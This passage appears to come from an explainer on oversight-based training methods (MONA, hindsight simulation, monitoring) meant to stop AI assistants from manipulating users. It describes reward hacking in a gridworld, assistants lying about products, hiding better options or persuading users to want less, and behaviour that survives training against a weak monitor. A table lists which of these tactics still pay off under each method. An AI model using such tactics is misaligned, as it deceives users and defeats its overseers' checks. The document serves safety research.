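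The drawback is that the model can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. In a chat, the model might similarly fail to learn to ask an unusual question that turns out to be what the user needed.

Developers can also choose something in between by counting outcomes for a few steps and forecasting the rest. Longer horizons usually improve performance but leave more room for harmful plans. In a gridworld where an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice, the agent became more likely to do so as the horizon grew. CollabLLM's two-turn window may therefore offer some protection against slow manipulation, but it also leaves out the benefit of a tutor's hint that helps later.

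How the overseer makes the forecast also matters. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest for overseers to ask whether the step would help them finish the task themselves, but this is also very restrictive. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the step will be if the model continues the task.

As the loan experiment showed, simulating the rest of the task removes most of the protection, though the model still can't learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulation leaves out. Learned action values have the same problem if the training data includes conversations where steering raised the score, even though the model is trained on one reply at a time.

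### What hindsight leaves in place

Hindsight simulation removes the benefit of raising false hopes, as long as the assistant can't influence the simulated facts, but the assistant can still benefit from changing what the user hopes for.

The customer in the earlier example needs 8K resolution, but no television in the shop has it. In hindsight, leaving is worth 0 and buying on a false claim is worth −1. If the chatbot instead persuades the customer that 4K is enough, and they buy the cheapest television, the purchase is worth 1 when judged by their new wish but still −1 when judged by their original requirement.

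Neither judgment is always right. If the customer has a small living room, 4K may well be enough and the chatbot has given good advice, but if they need 8K for work, it has talked them into the wrong product. An evaluator has to know both what the television can do and why the customer wanted 8K.

The table compares what an assistant could still gain under each method.

| Way to raise the score | Hindsight simulation | MONA |
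|---|---|---|
| Claim a feature that the product lacks | Fails if the evaluator learns the truth | Works if the overseer believes it |
| Hide a better product | Works if the evaluator never learns of it | Works if the overseer doesn't know of it |
| Persuade the user to want less | Works if the evaluator judges by the new wish | Works only if the overseer approves |
| Exploit a mistake in the simulation | Works | Has no simulation to exploit |
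| Follow a plan that the overseer can't understand | Works if the simulated result is good | Earns no extra approval |

Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight simulation addresses sycophancy, which MONA can't prevent within a single reply, but argue that it encourages strategies spread over several steps. For future systems far more capable than people, they think it is safer to use forecasts and find other ways to deal with sycophancy. For the systems of early 2025, they recommended trying more monitoring before MONA.

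Monitoring also has limits if developers train on its results. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour the monitor misses survives. The booking assistant that stopped lying and started discouraging customers fits that description.

The choice between forecasts and outcomes probably depends on the task. An overseer who knows the plausible readings of a request can often predict whether a question will change the answer, so MONA would lose little by relying on forecasts there. Predicting whether a hint will help a particular student is much harder, and an outcome such as a later test may be more reliable. Outcomes are riskiest to train on when they consist only of the user's approval, because the assistant can change that approval without improving anything else.
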